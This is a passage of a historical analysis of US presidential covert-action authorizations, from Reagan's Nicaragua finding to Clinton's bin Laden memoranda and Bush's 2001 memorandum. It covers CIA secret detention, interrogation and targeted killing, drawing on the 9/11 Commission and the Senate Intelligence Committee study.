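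The Senate committee objected to the finding's vague objectives, withheld its approval of funds and obtained a revised text, as critics of broad findings usually recommend. Less than four months later, the CIA was mining harbors under that text. The revision had clarified the purpose of the war but left many of its methods open. If the finding had limited the CIA to training and supplying the Contras, or had ruled out attacks on shipping, Reagan would have had to sign an amendment and report it before the CIA laid the first mine.

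The one clear restriction on means, the promise to keep Americans out of paramilitary operations, may not have held either. Moynihan said that the CIA had used "American mines from an American ship under American command". Even if the crews who laid the mines came from other countries, that is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

Poor notice to Congress also did damage, because the Senate voted for $21 million more for the Contras on 5 April, five days before Casey explained the mining to its intelligence committee. The lopsided vote of 10 April suggests that earlier notice would have provoked strong opposition, and Reagan might have dropped the plan. But the committees still could not have blocked it, and presidential review was no safeguard because Reagan wanted the war to intensify.

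The committees learned about other CIA activities in Nicaragua from journalists. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Activities of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (1985) describes a Spanish-language manual that the CIA wrote for the Contras in 1983. The manual advised hiring professional criminals and "neutralizing" Sandinista officials. The House committee received its copy from an Associated Press reporter in September 1984 and concluded that the manual raised questions about both the Boland Amendment and the ban on assassination. The manual was minor compared with the mining of harbors, and no president would normally review one, but the finding's general approval of paramilitary support left room for both.

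### Funding limits in place of a veto

Congress could not cancel the finding, but it could refuse to pay for the program. Its first attempt, the Boland Amendment of 1982, restricted only the purpose of the spending. These limits were "narrow", according to a legal analysis from White House files at the Reagan Library. The administration could meet them by describing its aims differently.

The $24 million cap was harder to evade, because the CIA would run out of money whatever purpose it claimed. It also barred the agency from drawing on its contingency reserve for more. But the cap encouraged attacks while funds remained, as the interagency group's advice to Reagan shows.

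The CIA had already looked for a way around a possible cutoff. In July 1983 it asked the Defense Department for $28 million in free equipment, which it could stockpile for the Contras without spending its own budget. The department's general counsel concluded that the law required the CIA to pay for everything except surplus items. The CIA received three surplus Cessna aircraft for free and bought a small amount of other equipment.

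After the mining became public, the House refused the extra $21 million, and the Senate dropped it in July 1984. In October, Congress cut off military support for the Contras until 28 February 1985. After that date, the president could get new money only if he reported why it was needed and what it was for, and Congress approved it by joint resolution. The law on findings did not give Congress this power of approval, so Congress created it for this one program.

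The White House evaded the ban. From May 1984, when the CIA's money ran out, North and others on the National Security Council staff raised funds from foreign governments with Reagan's knowledge. They also supervised the Contras' arms purchases, advised on their military operations, and hid this work from Congress. Congress restored aid in October 1986, with $100 million for the following year.

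## The narrow orders against Osama bin Laden, 1998 to 2000

Between August 1998 and December 1999, President Clinton signed at least five memoranda of notification about capturing Osama bin Laden and his lieutenants. Bin Laden led al Qaeda, the network that bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, and he lived in Afghanistan under the protection of its Taliban rulers. The memoranda specified which partners the CIA could use, whom those partners could pursue and when they could kill, whereas Reagan's one-page finding had covered a whole war in Nicaragua.

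The fullest public account of these orders is *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The Commission interviewed Clinton and his advisers and found that they disagreed with the CIA about whether the agency ever had permission to kill bin Laden.

### The broad finding already in force

The CIA probably did not need new presidential authorization to pursue bin Laden. Clinton had inherited a covert program against terrorism, as Daugherty notes. A 1986 finding authorized covert action against terrorism worldwide, and the 9/11 Commission thought it probably gave the agency enough authority for its early 1998 plan to capture bin Laden.

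Under that plan, Afghan tribesmen working for the CIA would enter Tarnak Farms, a walled compound near Kandahar, at night and seize bin Laden. They would hide him for up to a month before a CIA plane took him to the United States or an Arab country for trial. On 18 May 1998 the agency's managers reviewed a draft memorandum authorizing the raid. The Commission suggested that the managers wanted written proof that they were not acting on their own, because critics had once called the CIA a "rogue elephant".

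James Pavitt, the second-ranking official in the CIA's operations directorate, worried that people would die, and he seems to have thought the plan looked slightly like an assassination. It would also cost several million dollars, which he did not want to take from his existing budget or request from the congressional committees.

CIA director George Tenet called off the raid in late May, before Clinton had signed anything. Tenet told the Commission that he alone had decided, on the advice of his senior operations officers, though some colleagues believed the decision came from the White House. The 1986 finding had not made anyone more willing to take the risks of a raid. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center put the chance of success at about 30 percent, and the head of its bin Laden unit heard that cabinet-level officials feared civilian deaths, losses among the tribesmen, and recriminations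 if bin Laden died.

### Five memoranda in sixteen months

| Memorandum | Who would act | Against whom | When they could kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | The tribal group | Bin Laden and his associates | Only in self-defense during a capture |
| December 1998 | The tribal group | Bin Laden and his lieutenants | If capture was not feasible |
| February 1999 | The Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main armed opponents | Bin Laden | Unclear |
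| July 1999 | Several foreign governments | Bin Laden and his main lieutenants | During a capture, apart from one separate operation |
| December 1999 | Foreign partners | Bin Laden's lieutenants | If necessary during a capture |

Clinton signed the August memorandum in response to the embassy bombings. On 20 August the Navy also fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan to try to kill bin Laden and his chief lieutenants, and probably missed him by a few hours. For the next four months, the armed forces could plan to kill bin Laden, while the CIA's tribesmen still had to try to capture him alive.

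By December, officials expected any raid to end in a gunfight. Early drafts of a new memorandum still authorized the tribesmen only to capture bin Laden and would have paid them only if they did. On 21 December the CIA's leaders asked to pay them whether they captured or killed him. Tenet and Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, then went further, and the text that Clinton approved on 24 December let the tribesmen kill bin Laden if they and the CIA judged that they could not capture him.

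The administration reasoned that killing someone who posed an imminent threat to the United States was self-defense, not assassination. Two government lawyers told the 9/11 Commission that they had concluded killing bin Laden would not violate the ban on assassination in Executive Order 12333. Attorney General Janet Reno raised no legal objection but warned Clinton that al Qaeda might retaliate against American officials.

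Tenet's instructions to the field also barred the tribesmen from killing or abusing bin Laden or his lieutenants if they surrendered, and required them to avoid killing others unnecessarily. If they broke these rules, the CIA would not pay them. The tribesmen answered that they would do their best to take bin Laden alive and did not intend to kill him.

In February 1999 Tenet asked Clinton to give the Northern Alliance the same authority. The draft repeated the December wording, but Clinton replaced key phrases with more ambiguous ones. He later told the Commission that he could not remember why. Tenet saw no significance in the changes and understood the revised order as a return to the August terms.

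Later in 1999 the lawyers returned to the August 1998 language as they added partners. Clinton reportedly also approved one narrow operation that would have killed bin Laden if it had succeeded. The December 1999 memorandum came during a scare over attacks planned for the millennium. According to *From Threat to Threat*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the memorandum let foreign partners detain al Qaeda lieutenants without handing them over to the United States. When the National Security Council staff sent the draft to the CIA, they cited the August 1998 and July 1999 memoranda as precedents, but not the one that had most clearly allowed killing.

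### What the White House meant and what the CIA understood

Clinton and Berger told the 9/11 Commission that the president's intent had been clear and that he wanted bin Laden dead. Tenet said that, apart from one specific case, the CIA could kill bin Laden only in the course of a capture operation. The agency's senior managers, operators and lawyers understood their orders the same way.

The December 1998 wording for the tribal group supports the White House's position, but it allowed the tribesmen to kill bin Laden only if capture was judged not feasible. The Commission thought that the CIA and the tribesmen had clearly already made that judgment. If so, the tribesmen could have planned to kill him from the start. But a cautious officer could read the same words as requiring them to look for a way to capture him each time. The CIA had the better case for most later partners, because the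 lawyers had returned to language that allowed force only during a capture.

Secrecy added to the confusion. The secretaries of state and defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Reno learned of the December memorandum from a White House lawyer, and none of them could keep a copy. Tenet did not remember the episode when the Commission asked, although his own message had carried the instructions to the field. Officers who had seen only the other memoranda would reasonably have concluded that they had to attempt a capture.

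### What the limits cost

The Commission called the dispute "somewhat academic" because nobody had tested the limits of the authority. The tribesmen staged no attack on bin Laden in 1999, though they now had permission to kill him. In August 2000 they reported that they had abandoned an ambush of his convoy after seeing women and children in one of the vehicles. The CIA could not confirm the story, but it told the White House that the tribesmen had acted within its authorities.

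The limits may have done more harm with Ahmed Shah Massoud, the Northern Alliance's commander. When CIA officers told him that the United States wanted bin Laden captured, not killed, he replied, "You guys are crazy". Gary Schroen, the CIA's lead officer in the field, thought the condition inhibited Massoud's forces but did not completely stop them. Distance was also a problem, because bin Laden usually stayed near Kandahar, far from Massoud's front lines.

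In December 1999 Massoud offered to fire rockets at Derunta, a bin Laden training complex. CIA officers feared that agreeing might violate the assassination ban, so the agency told him not to attack without explicit American permission. In the Commission's account, this is the clearest example of legal doubt holding back an operation. The Commission did not say whether bin Laden was at Derunta or what the rockets might have achieved.

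The best-documented missed chances involved cruise missiles, which belonged to the military and did not depend on the CIA's memoranda:

- On 20 December 1998 the CIA placed bin Laden in a house in Kandahar for the night. The general in charge of the region predicted well over 200 civilian casualties, while an intelligence officer at the Pentagon estimated half as many. Clinton's advisers decided against recommending a strike. Later intelligence suggested that bin Laden had left before the missiles would have arrived.
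- In February 1999 bin Laden was visiting a desert hunting camp used by guests from the United Arab Emirates. Officials doubted the intelligence and feared killing an Emirati prince. Schroen considered the reports very reliable and still believed in 2004 that the United States had lost a chance to kill bin Laden.
- In May 1999 several sources tracked bin Laden around Kandahar for five days and nights. The Commission considered this probably the best opportunity of all. A senior military officer said that Tenet had put the odds that the intelligence was accurate at 50-50, and thought this had decided the matter. Tenet remembered only a single uncorroborated source and a risk to civilians. The CIA was also under heavy criticism that month because its faulty intelligence had led American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

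By the end of 1999 the CIA gave the tribesmen and a team from Uzbekistan each less than a 10 percent chance of capturing bin Laden, and Massoud less than 15 percent. It thought American special forces would have a 95 percent chance if the government sent them, but saw less than a 5 percent chance that it would. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the CIA's inspector general later criticized the agency for relying on one group "of questionable reliability".

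### Whether a broad finding would have helped

The best argument for a broad finding is that the CIA seldom knew where bin Laden was for long. In May 1999 the head of its bin Laden unit counted three chances to get him in 36 hours. Officers could not draft a memorandum, clear it with government lawyers and get the president's signature in that time. They needed authority in advance, for whichever partner was close enough to act.

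Under Clinton, each new partner required a new memorandum, and the terms could change each time. Officers who fear a later investigation will read ambiguous wording cautiously and ask Washington for permission, and the target may move while they wait. A partner like Massoud may conclude from all the conditions that the Americans are not serious. The CIA's *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report* (2015) treats the timing of wider covert action authority, which did not come until September 2001, as one of two key policy decisions before the attacks.

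The argument is plausible, but the Commission's evidence gives it only limited support. Approval could be quick. Clinton signed the December 1998 memorandum three days after the CIA asked for stronger language, and a field officer passed the instructions to the tribesmen three days later. Wider authority also did not end the hesitation. Tenet canceled the Tarnak Farms raid while the 1986 finding was in force, and the tribesmen did not use their permission to kill. Clinton's advisers rejected missile strikes meant to kill bin Laden because they doubted the intelligence and feared civilian deaths, and no finding could have changed either concern.

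A broad finding might not have helped even with Massoud's rocket offer, the strongest example in its favor. If it had allowed "any lawful means", as the broad missile finding did, CIA officers would still have had to ask whether using the rockets was lawful. Government lawyers had answered a very similar question a year earlier, when they concluded that killing bin Laden would not violate the assassination ban. After the August 1998 strikes, the administration also publicly defended the use of force against terrorist infrastructure, according to the Clinton Presidential Library. One sentence allowing Massoud to attack al Qaeda's camps would probably have resolved the question.

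Unclear drafting therefore seems to have done more harm than narrow authority. The December 1998 memorandum was narrow, but its rule on killing was fairly clear. The memorandum for Massoud was about as narrow but much less clear, because Clinton had changed the wording without explaining why. His edits show how closely a president can review an operation when authority is specific, but here that review caused some of the confusion.

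The narrowness of the orders was still partly to blame, because it allowed the wording to change from one partner to the next. A single memorandum could have covered every Afghan partner under the December rule on killing, with copies for the officers who had to apply it. It would have been broader about who could act while still making clear when they could kill.

The CIA drafted a much broader authority after President George W. Bush took office. Tenet delivered it to Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, on 28 March 2001. According to the 9/11 Commission, the agency had written it to give itself "the broadest possible discretion permissible under the law". But Tenet argued that the administration should decide on its policy before the legal authority, and Hadley agreed to put the draft on hold. On 10 September Hadley asked for new drafts broad enough to cover any further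 covert action against bin Laden. Within days of the attacks on 11 September, Tenet was seeking wider authority.

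## The memorandum of 17 September 2001 and the growth of secret detention

Tenet obtained that authority on 17 September 2001, when President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification. Among other things, it allowed the CIA to secretly capture and detain people. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the agency later held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad, at least 26 of whom did not meet the memorandum's standard for detention. The CIA also used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", such as waterboarding and long sleep deprivation, on at least 39 of the prisoners, although the memorandum did not mention interrogation.

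The committee's full study is more than 6,700 pages long and remains secret. The public summary quotes the key words of the memorandum's detention clause but not the whole memorandum.

### Tenet's request

Tenet's draft would have let the CIA use "the full range of covert instruments, including deadly force", according to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by the national security blog emptywheel. It would also have let Tenet and his senior deputies approve "snatch" operations abroad themselves, which Woodward called "truly exceptional power". The request also involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Tenet no longer wanted to return to the president for each new partner, as the CIA had done under Clinton.

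The draft was a memorandum of notification rather than a new finding because it changed an existing one. In Woodward's account, Tenet presented it as a modification of the worldwide counterterrorism finding that Reagan had signed in 1986. It replaced five memoranda signed by Clinton. The CIA had long obtained its counterterrorism powers by modifying older findings. The draft was also consistent with the 1993 directive, which required a new finding only for a new objective. Fighting terrorism had been the objective since 1986, although the means and scale had changed enormously.

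Using a memorandum did not relieve Bush of any duty to notify Congress, but it meant that nobody had to justify the program's objectives again. Powers that the Senate Intelligence Committee called "unprecedented" therefore rested on a 15-year-old statement of purpose.

On 20 September, three days after the memorandum, the CIA's executive director, A. B. Krongard, wrote to the leaders of the intelligence committees and of the subcommittees that fund the agency. In the letters, which are in the CIA's *Reprogramming-Blanket Authority for FY 01 Funds* (2001) and do not mention the memorandum, he announced that the agency intended to shift money to counterterrorism. Its managers would review all the funds left in that year's budget, including covert action funds, to see whether any were available. The committees would get the details only after the fiscal year closed at the end of the month.

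### The "continuing, serious threat" standard

The memorandum let the CIA capture and detain anyone who posed a "continuing, serious threat" of violence or death to Americans and American interests, or who was "planning terrorist activities". Before then, the CIA had only limited authority to detain specific, named people while prosecutors prepared criminal charges.

In the Senate Intelligence Committee's view, the new wording gave the CIA significant discretion over whom to hold, on what facts and for how long. The declassified words name no person, group or country, so officers could choose their own targets. They set no standard of proof, so officers could decide whether one informant's word or a suspicious phone call was enough. They also set no time limit, so the CIA could hold someone without trial for as long as it thought the threat continued.

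On 13 November 2001 a lawyer from the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told Senate committee staff that the prospect of holding people "forever" was "terrifying". The lawyer said that nobody wanted to be called back from retirement years later to decide what to do with a prisoner who was still dangerous, and that the CIA needed to find people who knew how to run prisons, "because we don't".

In February 2002 the committee's staff were worried that nobody had done a legal review of the new detention powers. The CIA lawyer replied that the talks with the staff were "the only peer review" the agency's lawyers had received on the memorandum. The CIA did not yet have any prisoners, so this was probably the best time to tighten the standard, but the staff could only ask questions.

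### From written approvals to "blanket" approval

At first the CIA kept decisions about detention with senior officials. On 8 October 2001 Tenet delegated control of capture and detention to James Pavitt, who by then headed the operations directorate, and Cofer Black, who headed the Counterterrorist Center. Tenet also ordered officers to put every request and approval in writing.

On 17 December, after ten weeks, Pavitt cancelled these rules for one region, whose name is redacted, and gave CIA officers there "blanket approval" to decide who met the memorandum's standard. The president had delegated the decision to the director, who had delegated it to Pavitt, who now delegated it to officers in the field. No one else had to review a detention there before it happened.

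By March 2002, CIA headquarters had loosened the standard and was telling officers that they could detain people who were not important targets themselves but might have information about people who were. Such people did not necessarily pose a threat, and the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the guidance went beyond the memorandum's language.

A Counterterrorist Center lawyer corrected the instruction more than a year later, in a cable dated 7 April 2003. The lawyer told officers that they needed an "articulable basis" for believing that a particular person posed a continuing, serious threat or was planning an attack. They could not hold people merely because they might know something useful or belonged to a certain group or family. By then the CIA had detained at least 40 people. The cable shows that the memorandum's wording limited detention when a lawyer applied it carefully,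 but the blanket approval had removed the step at which a lawyer would normally have done so.

### The first secret prison

The CIA did not originally plan to run secret prisons. In September 2001 headquarters told its stations that any detention site would have to meet American standards for prisoners of war. That autumn senior officials concluded that a US military base abroad was the "best option". They warned that detention in any foreign country posed "uncontrollable risks" and that exposure would become more likely the longer the agency held people there.

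The plan changed in late March 2002, when Pakistani authorities working with the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah. The CIA considered him a senior al Qaeda figure, although the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency had greatly overstated his role. Officers spent four days deciding where to hold him. They rejected military custody partly because the military would have had to declare him to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which visits wartime prisoners. They also feared that they would lose control of him to the military or the FBI if he were held at Guantanamo Bay. They chose a country whose name remains secret, partly because American courts had no jurisdiction there.

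On 29 March Bush approved the plan at his daily intelligence briefing. The CIA would "have to acknowledge certain gaps" in its preparations, according to an internal email that day. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, suggested holding Abu Zubaydah on a ship, but CIA records show no further discussion among Bush's senior advisers. The National Security Council's principals, the State Department and the American ambassador in the host country had no part in the decision.

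Bush therefore did review one major step separately, but quickly and without the interagency advice that a new covert action normally receives. According to CIA records, this prison was also the last whose location he or Vice President Dick Cheney knew. The White House chose not to learn about later sites, so that nobody could reveal them by accident.

The president therefore had no say over where the program grew most. In June 2002 CIA headquarters approved more than $200,000 to build a prison that the Senate study calls COBALT. It opened that September and eventually held 64 prisoners, more than half of the program's known total. Guards kept them shackled in complete darkness, with loud music and a bucket for waste. The CIA put a junior officer with no experience of handling prisoners in charge. In November 2002 the prisoner Gul Rahman died there, probably of hypothermia, after officers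 left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. The agency's leaders and senior lawyers later told its inspector general that they had known little or nothing about operations at COBALT.

### Methods the memorandum never mentioned

In early November 2001, CIA headquarters still expected its interrogators to use only methods that American courts generally accepted. By 26 November, the agency's lawyers were circulating a draft memo suggesting that officers charged with torture could argue that it had been necessary to prevent imminent harm to others.

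The CIA drew up its interrogation methods in July 2002 for use on Abu Zubaydah, based on proposals from two contract psychologists. Both had worked at an Air Force school that prepares American troops for mistreatment in captivity, and neither had ever been an interrogator. The methods included slamming a prisoner against a wall, shutting him in a small box, depriving him of sleep and waterboarding him, which means pouring water over a cloth on his face so that he feels he is drowning.

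The CIA asked the Justice Department whether these methods were legal. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved them orally in late July. On 1 August, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued a written opinion approving ten methods for use on Abu Zubaydah. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the lawyers relied on the CIA's claim that his interrogators were certain he was hiding information about planned attacks. But the interrogators had written that they aimed to become confident he was not holding anything back. After nearly three weeks of almost continuous use, they judged the methods a success because he had revealed no new threat.

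The Justice Department had warned that its advice might not apply if the facts changed. The CIA still applied the opinion to other prisoners, though the department issued no opinions on them until August 2004. Interrogators also used the methods on at least 17 people without the required approval from CIA headquarters.

Accounts differ on whether Bush approved the methods in 2002. The CIA prepared talking points for briefing him, and removed the reference to waterboarding after comments from the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales. On 2 August, a National Security Council lawyer told Tenet's chief of staff that nobody would brief the president but that Tenet had "policy approval" to go ahead. CIA records date Bush's first briefing on the methods to April 2006, but Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had discussed them with Tenet in 2002 and personally approved them.

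Tenet told the CIA's inspector general in August 2003 that he had never spoken to the president about the interrogation program. A memoir by John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer at the time, also contradicts Bush's account. Tenet's statement probably deserves more weight because he made it much closer to the events. But he made it during an internal investigation, and Bush may have reviewed the methods with him in a conversation that left no record. Congress had tried to rule out such unrecorded conversations in 1991 by requiring presidents to put findings in writing.

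The other dispute is whether the memorandum covered these methods. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, wrote in the study's foreword that the September 2001 authorities neither authorized nor contemplated coercive interrogation. The CIA acted as if they did. The first formal rules on interrogation, which Tenet issued in January 2003, were titled as guidelines for interrogations "pursuant to" the memorandum.

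The CIA's best argument is that permission to detain terrorists implies permission to question them, and that questioning is ordinary intelligence gathering, which needs no finding. This is reasonable for ordinary questioning but much weaker for methods that the agency's own lawyers thought might require a defense against torture charges. If the 1993 directive was still in force, the move to waterboarding seems clearly to have called for a new memorandum, because it changed the program's risks so much. The Justice Department's opinion could not take its place, because the department's lawyers considered whether the methods violated the law against torture, not whether the president had authorized them.

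### People who did not meet the standard

The Senate Intelligence Committee counted someone as wrongly detained only if the CIA itself had concluded that the person did not meet the memorandum's standard. It left out cases that CIA officers still disputed. Even so, it found 26, or 22 percent of the known prisoners. They included:

- a man with an intellectual disability, whose crying the CIA recorded to put pressure on a relative
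- two former CIA sources
- two men whom the CIA linked to al Qaeda only because another prisoner had invented the connection under harsh interrogation
- Abu Hudhaifa, whom interrogators put in ice water and kept awake on his feet for 66 hours before the CIA decided he was probably not the man it wanted
- Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen whose long detention the CIA's inspector general found unjustified

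Abu Hudhaifa was detained because of mistaken identity, which could happen under a narrow finding too. But officers held the man with the disability because they thought he would be useful against someone else, which the memorandum's text did not allow. A lawyer who reviewed his case beforehand would have had good reason to stop the detention.

Officers sometimes knowingly evaded the limit. They sent at least four people to a host country's jails because those people did not qualify for CIA detention, though the host country had no reason of its own to hold them. The officer who ran COBALT wrote in an email that he paid local officers "a few hundred bucks a month" to use their cells, "no questions asked".

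Poor records also made later review difficult. The CIA did not prepare written assessments of whether the prisoners in COBALT's country met the standard. In December 2003 the CIA station there reported the "unsettling discovery" that it was holding a number of people about whom it knew "very little". Five years later an internal count reached at least 112 prisoners. According to an officer's email, CIA director Michael Hayden told the officer to keep the number at 98, in line with what the agency had told Congress.

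### Who reviewed the program, and what they knew

The program's growth did receive some separate review. Bush approved the first prison, Justice Department lawyers approved the methods, and senior officials reaffirmed the program in 2003. But most of these people saw only part of the program, often late, and depended on the CIA for their facts.

| Who | When the CIA briefed them on the harsh methods | How far the program had gone |
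|---|---|---|
| Condoleezza Rice, national security adviser | By July 2002 | The CIA had not yet used the methods |
| Leaders of the two intelligence committees | September 2002 | The CIA had used them on Abu Zubaydah |
| Colin Powell, secretary of state, and Rumsfeld | September 2003 | Other officials had just reaffirmed the program |
| President Bush | April 2006, according to CIA records | The CIA had used them on 38 of 39 people |
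| The full Senate committee | 6 September 2006 | 117 of 119 people had entered CIA custody |

The 2003 review began because the White House had said publicly that the United States treated prisoners humanely, and the CIA worried that it might no longer have political support. In July Tenet asked Rice to reaffirm the policy. While waiting for an answer, CIA headquarters stopped approving the harshest methods.

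On 29 July Tenet and the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, briefed Cheney, Rice, Ashcroft, Gonzales and others. In their presentation, they warned that ending the program would "result in loss of life, possibly extensive". They also credited the harsh methods with stopping several attacks, but the Senate Intelligence Committee later found these claims inaccurate. Muller said that interrogators had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 119 times and Abu Zubaydah 42 times, but CIA records show at least 183 and 83 times. Cheney said that the CIA was carrying out administration policy, and Rice agreed.

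The people who reviewed the program had the power to stop it, but they decided that a full meeting of the National Security Council's principals was unnecessary. According to a CIA email, the official reason was to prevent leaks, but the White House also feared Powell would "blow his stack" if he learned what was happening. Powell and Rumsfeld, the officials most likely to object, received a 25-minute briefing in September, too late to influence the decision.

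The CIA's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, did not learn of the program until November 2002, after Gul Rahman's death. In a critical review in May 2004, he recommended that Tenet brief the president. In 2005 Porter Goss, Tenet's successor, asked the inspector general to finish his existing reviews of the program before starting others, and in 2007 Hayden ordered a review of the inspector general's office.

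In November 2001 Pavitt promised the Senate committee that it would hear about every person the CIA detained. On 18 April 2002 the agency told the committee that it had "no current plans to develop a detention facility", although Abu Zubaydah was already in one. When the committee's chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information late that year, CIA officials discussed how to get "off the hook on the cheap" and waited for him to leave the committee in January 2003.

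Until September 2006 the CIA shared information about the program only with the committee's chairman and vice chairman and a few of their staff. In 2005 the vice chairman, John Rockefeller, proposed a full investigation, but the committee did not approve it. That autumn the CIA briefed several Republican senators who were not on the committee, hoping to influence a bill on the treatment of prisoners, though it had still told most committee members nothing. The full committee got its first briefing a few hours before Bush publicly announced the program.

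Decisions to detain individual people received the least review. Even officials who knew about the methods did not normally decide whether a particular prisoner met the memorandum's standard. After the blanket approval, an officer in the field could make that decision alone.

### The CIA's response and the minority views

The CIA answered the study in June 2013. As quoted by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the agency admitted making mistakes and often taking too long to release people. Of the 26 cases, it had resolved only three within 31 days, and most had taken three to six months. But it insisted that the number of wrongful detentions was "far fewer" than 26, without giving a figure. It also argued that the difference between 119 prisoners and the fewer than 100 it had previously claimed was not "substantively meaningful".

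The CIA replied that the White House had dictated the limits on who in Congress could be told, though it admitted to having been "comfortable" with them. The White House helped keep the number of informed people small and chose not to learn where the prisons were, so it is inaccurate to describe the agency as deceiving everyone above it. This does not excuse the false information that the CIA gave to the people who were informed.

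The response also claimed that managers at every level had closely scrutinized the treatment of prisoners such as Abu Zubaydah "from the outset". That is hard to believe, because Muller, the agency's top lawyer, told the inspector general in 2003 that he could not keep up with the cables about interrogations and relied on monthly briefings.

The committee approved the study by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012 and voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to send the summary for release. In minority views, Saxby Chambliss, then the committee's vice chairman, and five other Republicans argued that the program had produced valuable intelligence, that the study wrongly accused the CIA of obstructing Congress and the White House, and that the study should have included interviews with the people involved.

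The complaint about the lack of interviews is partly justified. The committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA material but questioned none of the agency's officers. The CIA had refused to make its employees take part in interviews while the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. That investigation ended on 30 August 2012, more than three months before the committee's vote, so there was time for at least some interviews. The staff did use earlier interviews by the inspector general, including those with Tenet, Pavitt and Muller.

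New interviews might have settled whether Tenet and Bush spoke in 2002, or what CIA officers told members of Congress in meetings that left almost no written record. They would have been less likely to change the findings about detention, because the CIA's own cables recorded the blanket approval, the use of foreign jails and the agency's conclusions that particular prisoners did not meet the standard. Whether the methods worked also has little bearing on who authorized them.

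### The fight to keep the memorandum's role secret

The New York Times described the memorandum in 2006, citing three former intelligence officials. The government then spent years trying to keep the memorandum's role out of official documents. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued for records on the treatment of prisoners, and the government released Justice Department opinions with some words blacked out. It argued that the words revealed an intelligence method, which the law allowed it to withhold.

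At a hearing on 29 October 2009, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected that argument. He said the words described a "source of authority" and that hiding them would mislead readers. He offered to replace them with a neutral phrase, but the government refused and appealed. The transcripts appear in emptywheel's *The CIA Continues to Cover Up Bush's Authorization of Torture*, which worked out from context that the missing words referred to the memorandum. In May 2012 the appeals court ruled for the government.

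The secrecy hid a gap in the CIA's authority. A government lawyer told the appeals judges about a program in which the CIA "was authorized" to capture and detain terrorists and to interrogate them with enhanced techniques. As emptywheel noticed, the lawyer firmly included interrogation, which the memorandum did not mention. Nobody outside the government could check the claim against the memorandum.

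The government formally declassified the memorandum's role when it released the Senate study in December 2014, eight years after the Times report and five years after Hellerstein's ruling. It later released the title in a lawsuit by the journalist Jason Leopold. Emptywheel reported that the disputed words were "Presidential Memorandum of Notification of 17 September 2001". By November 2016, the study's page on the detention standard, headed *Overall History and Operation of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, was a public exhibit in another federal case.

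### How detention ended

Secret detention was collapsing well before a president banned it. The CIA had taken in at least 113 of its 119 known prisoners by the end of 2004. Press reports and pressure from host governments forced it to move prisoners out of all but one of the countries where it had set up prisons, and the Defense Department refused to take many of them. By early 2006, the agency was warning in talking points that the program "could collapse of its own weight".

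Congress and the Supreme Court added to the pressure on the program. Late in 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel treatment of prisoners. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that basic protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al Qaeda. The CIA suspended its harsh methods after the act passed and again after the ruling. On 6 September 2006 Bush acknowledged the program and announced that the remaining prisoners had been moved to Guantanamo Bay. But he did not give up the authority to detain people, and the CIA took in one more prisoner in 2007. It last used the harsh methods that November. In February 2008 Congress voted to limit the agency to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed the bill. The CIA held nobody after April 2008.

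President Obama formally ended the program on 22 January 2009. His Executive Order 13491 barred the CIA from holding anyone except on a "short-term, transitory basis" and restricted interrogators to the techniques in the Army manual. Feinstein warned in 2014 that a later president could reverse the order "with the stroke of a pen". In 2015 Congress wrote the interrogation limits into law, but not the ban on CIA detention.

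The order cancelled earlier directives on detention and interrogation only where they conflicted with it. It did not change the other powers the memorandum granted, including the power to kill.

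## Targeted killing under the 2001 memorandum

The memorandum of 17 September 2001 reportedly also let the CIA kill members of al Qaeda anywhere in the world without asking the president before each strike. The agency used this power in Yemen in November 2002. Hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan followed, most of them under President Obama, who inherited the authority from Bush.

### What is official and what journalists reported

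The government has released the memorandum's language on detention but not on killing. The closest thing to confirmation is Tenet's memoir, as quoted in emptywheel's *George Tenet’s Bureaucratic CYA*. Tenet wrote that on 15 September 2001 he proposed using armed Predator drones to kill bin Laden's main lieutenants. He recalled that Bush had granted "the broad operational authority I had asked for" by 20 September.

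The details come from journalists, who mostly relied on unnamed officials. According to Democracy Now!'s *Bush Directs CIA to Undertake Sweeping, Lethal Covert Action* (2001), the order called for destroying bin Laden and his network, and Bush added more than $1 billion, most of it for the new covert action. Lumpkin (2002) of the Associated Press reported that the order covered al Qaeda anywhere in the world and made no exception for American citizens.

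Risen and Johnston (2002) gave the fullest early account in *Bush Has Widened Authority of C.I.A. to Kill Terrorists*. The CIA had a list of about two dozen terrorist leaders it was authorized to kill if capture was impractical and it could keep civilian casualties low. Bush did not have to approve each name or each attack. The list set priorities, but the authority also covered al Qaeda members who were not on it.

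*CIA Had Secret Al Qaeda Plan* (Gorman, 2009) reports that in September 2001 officials drafted a cable that would have let officers "kill on sight" certain al Qaeda targets. They scrapped it, and the final terms allowed killing only if capture was too dangerous. Clinton had set a similar condition for the Afghan tribesmen in December 1998. Bush applied the condition to a whole network in any country and let the CIA do the killing itself.

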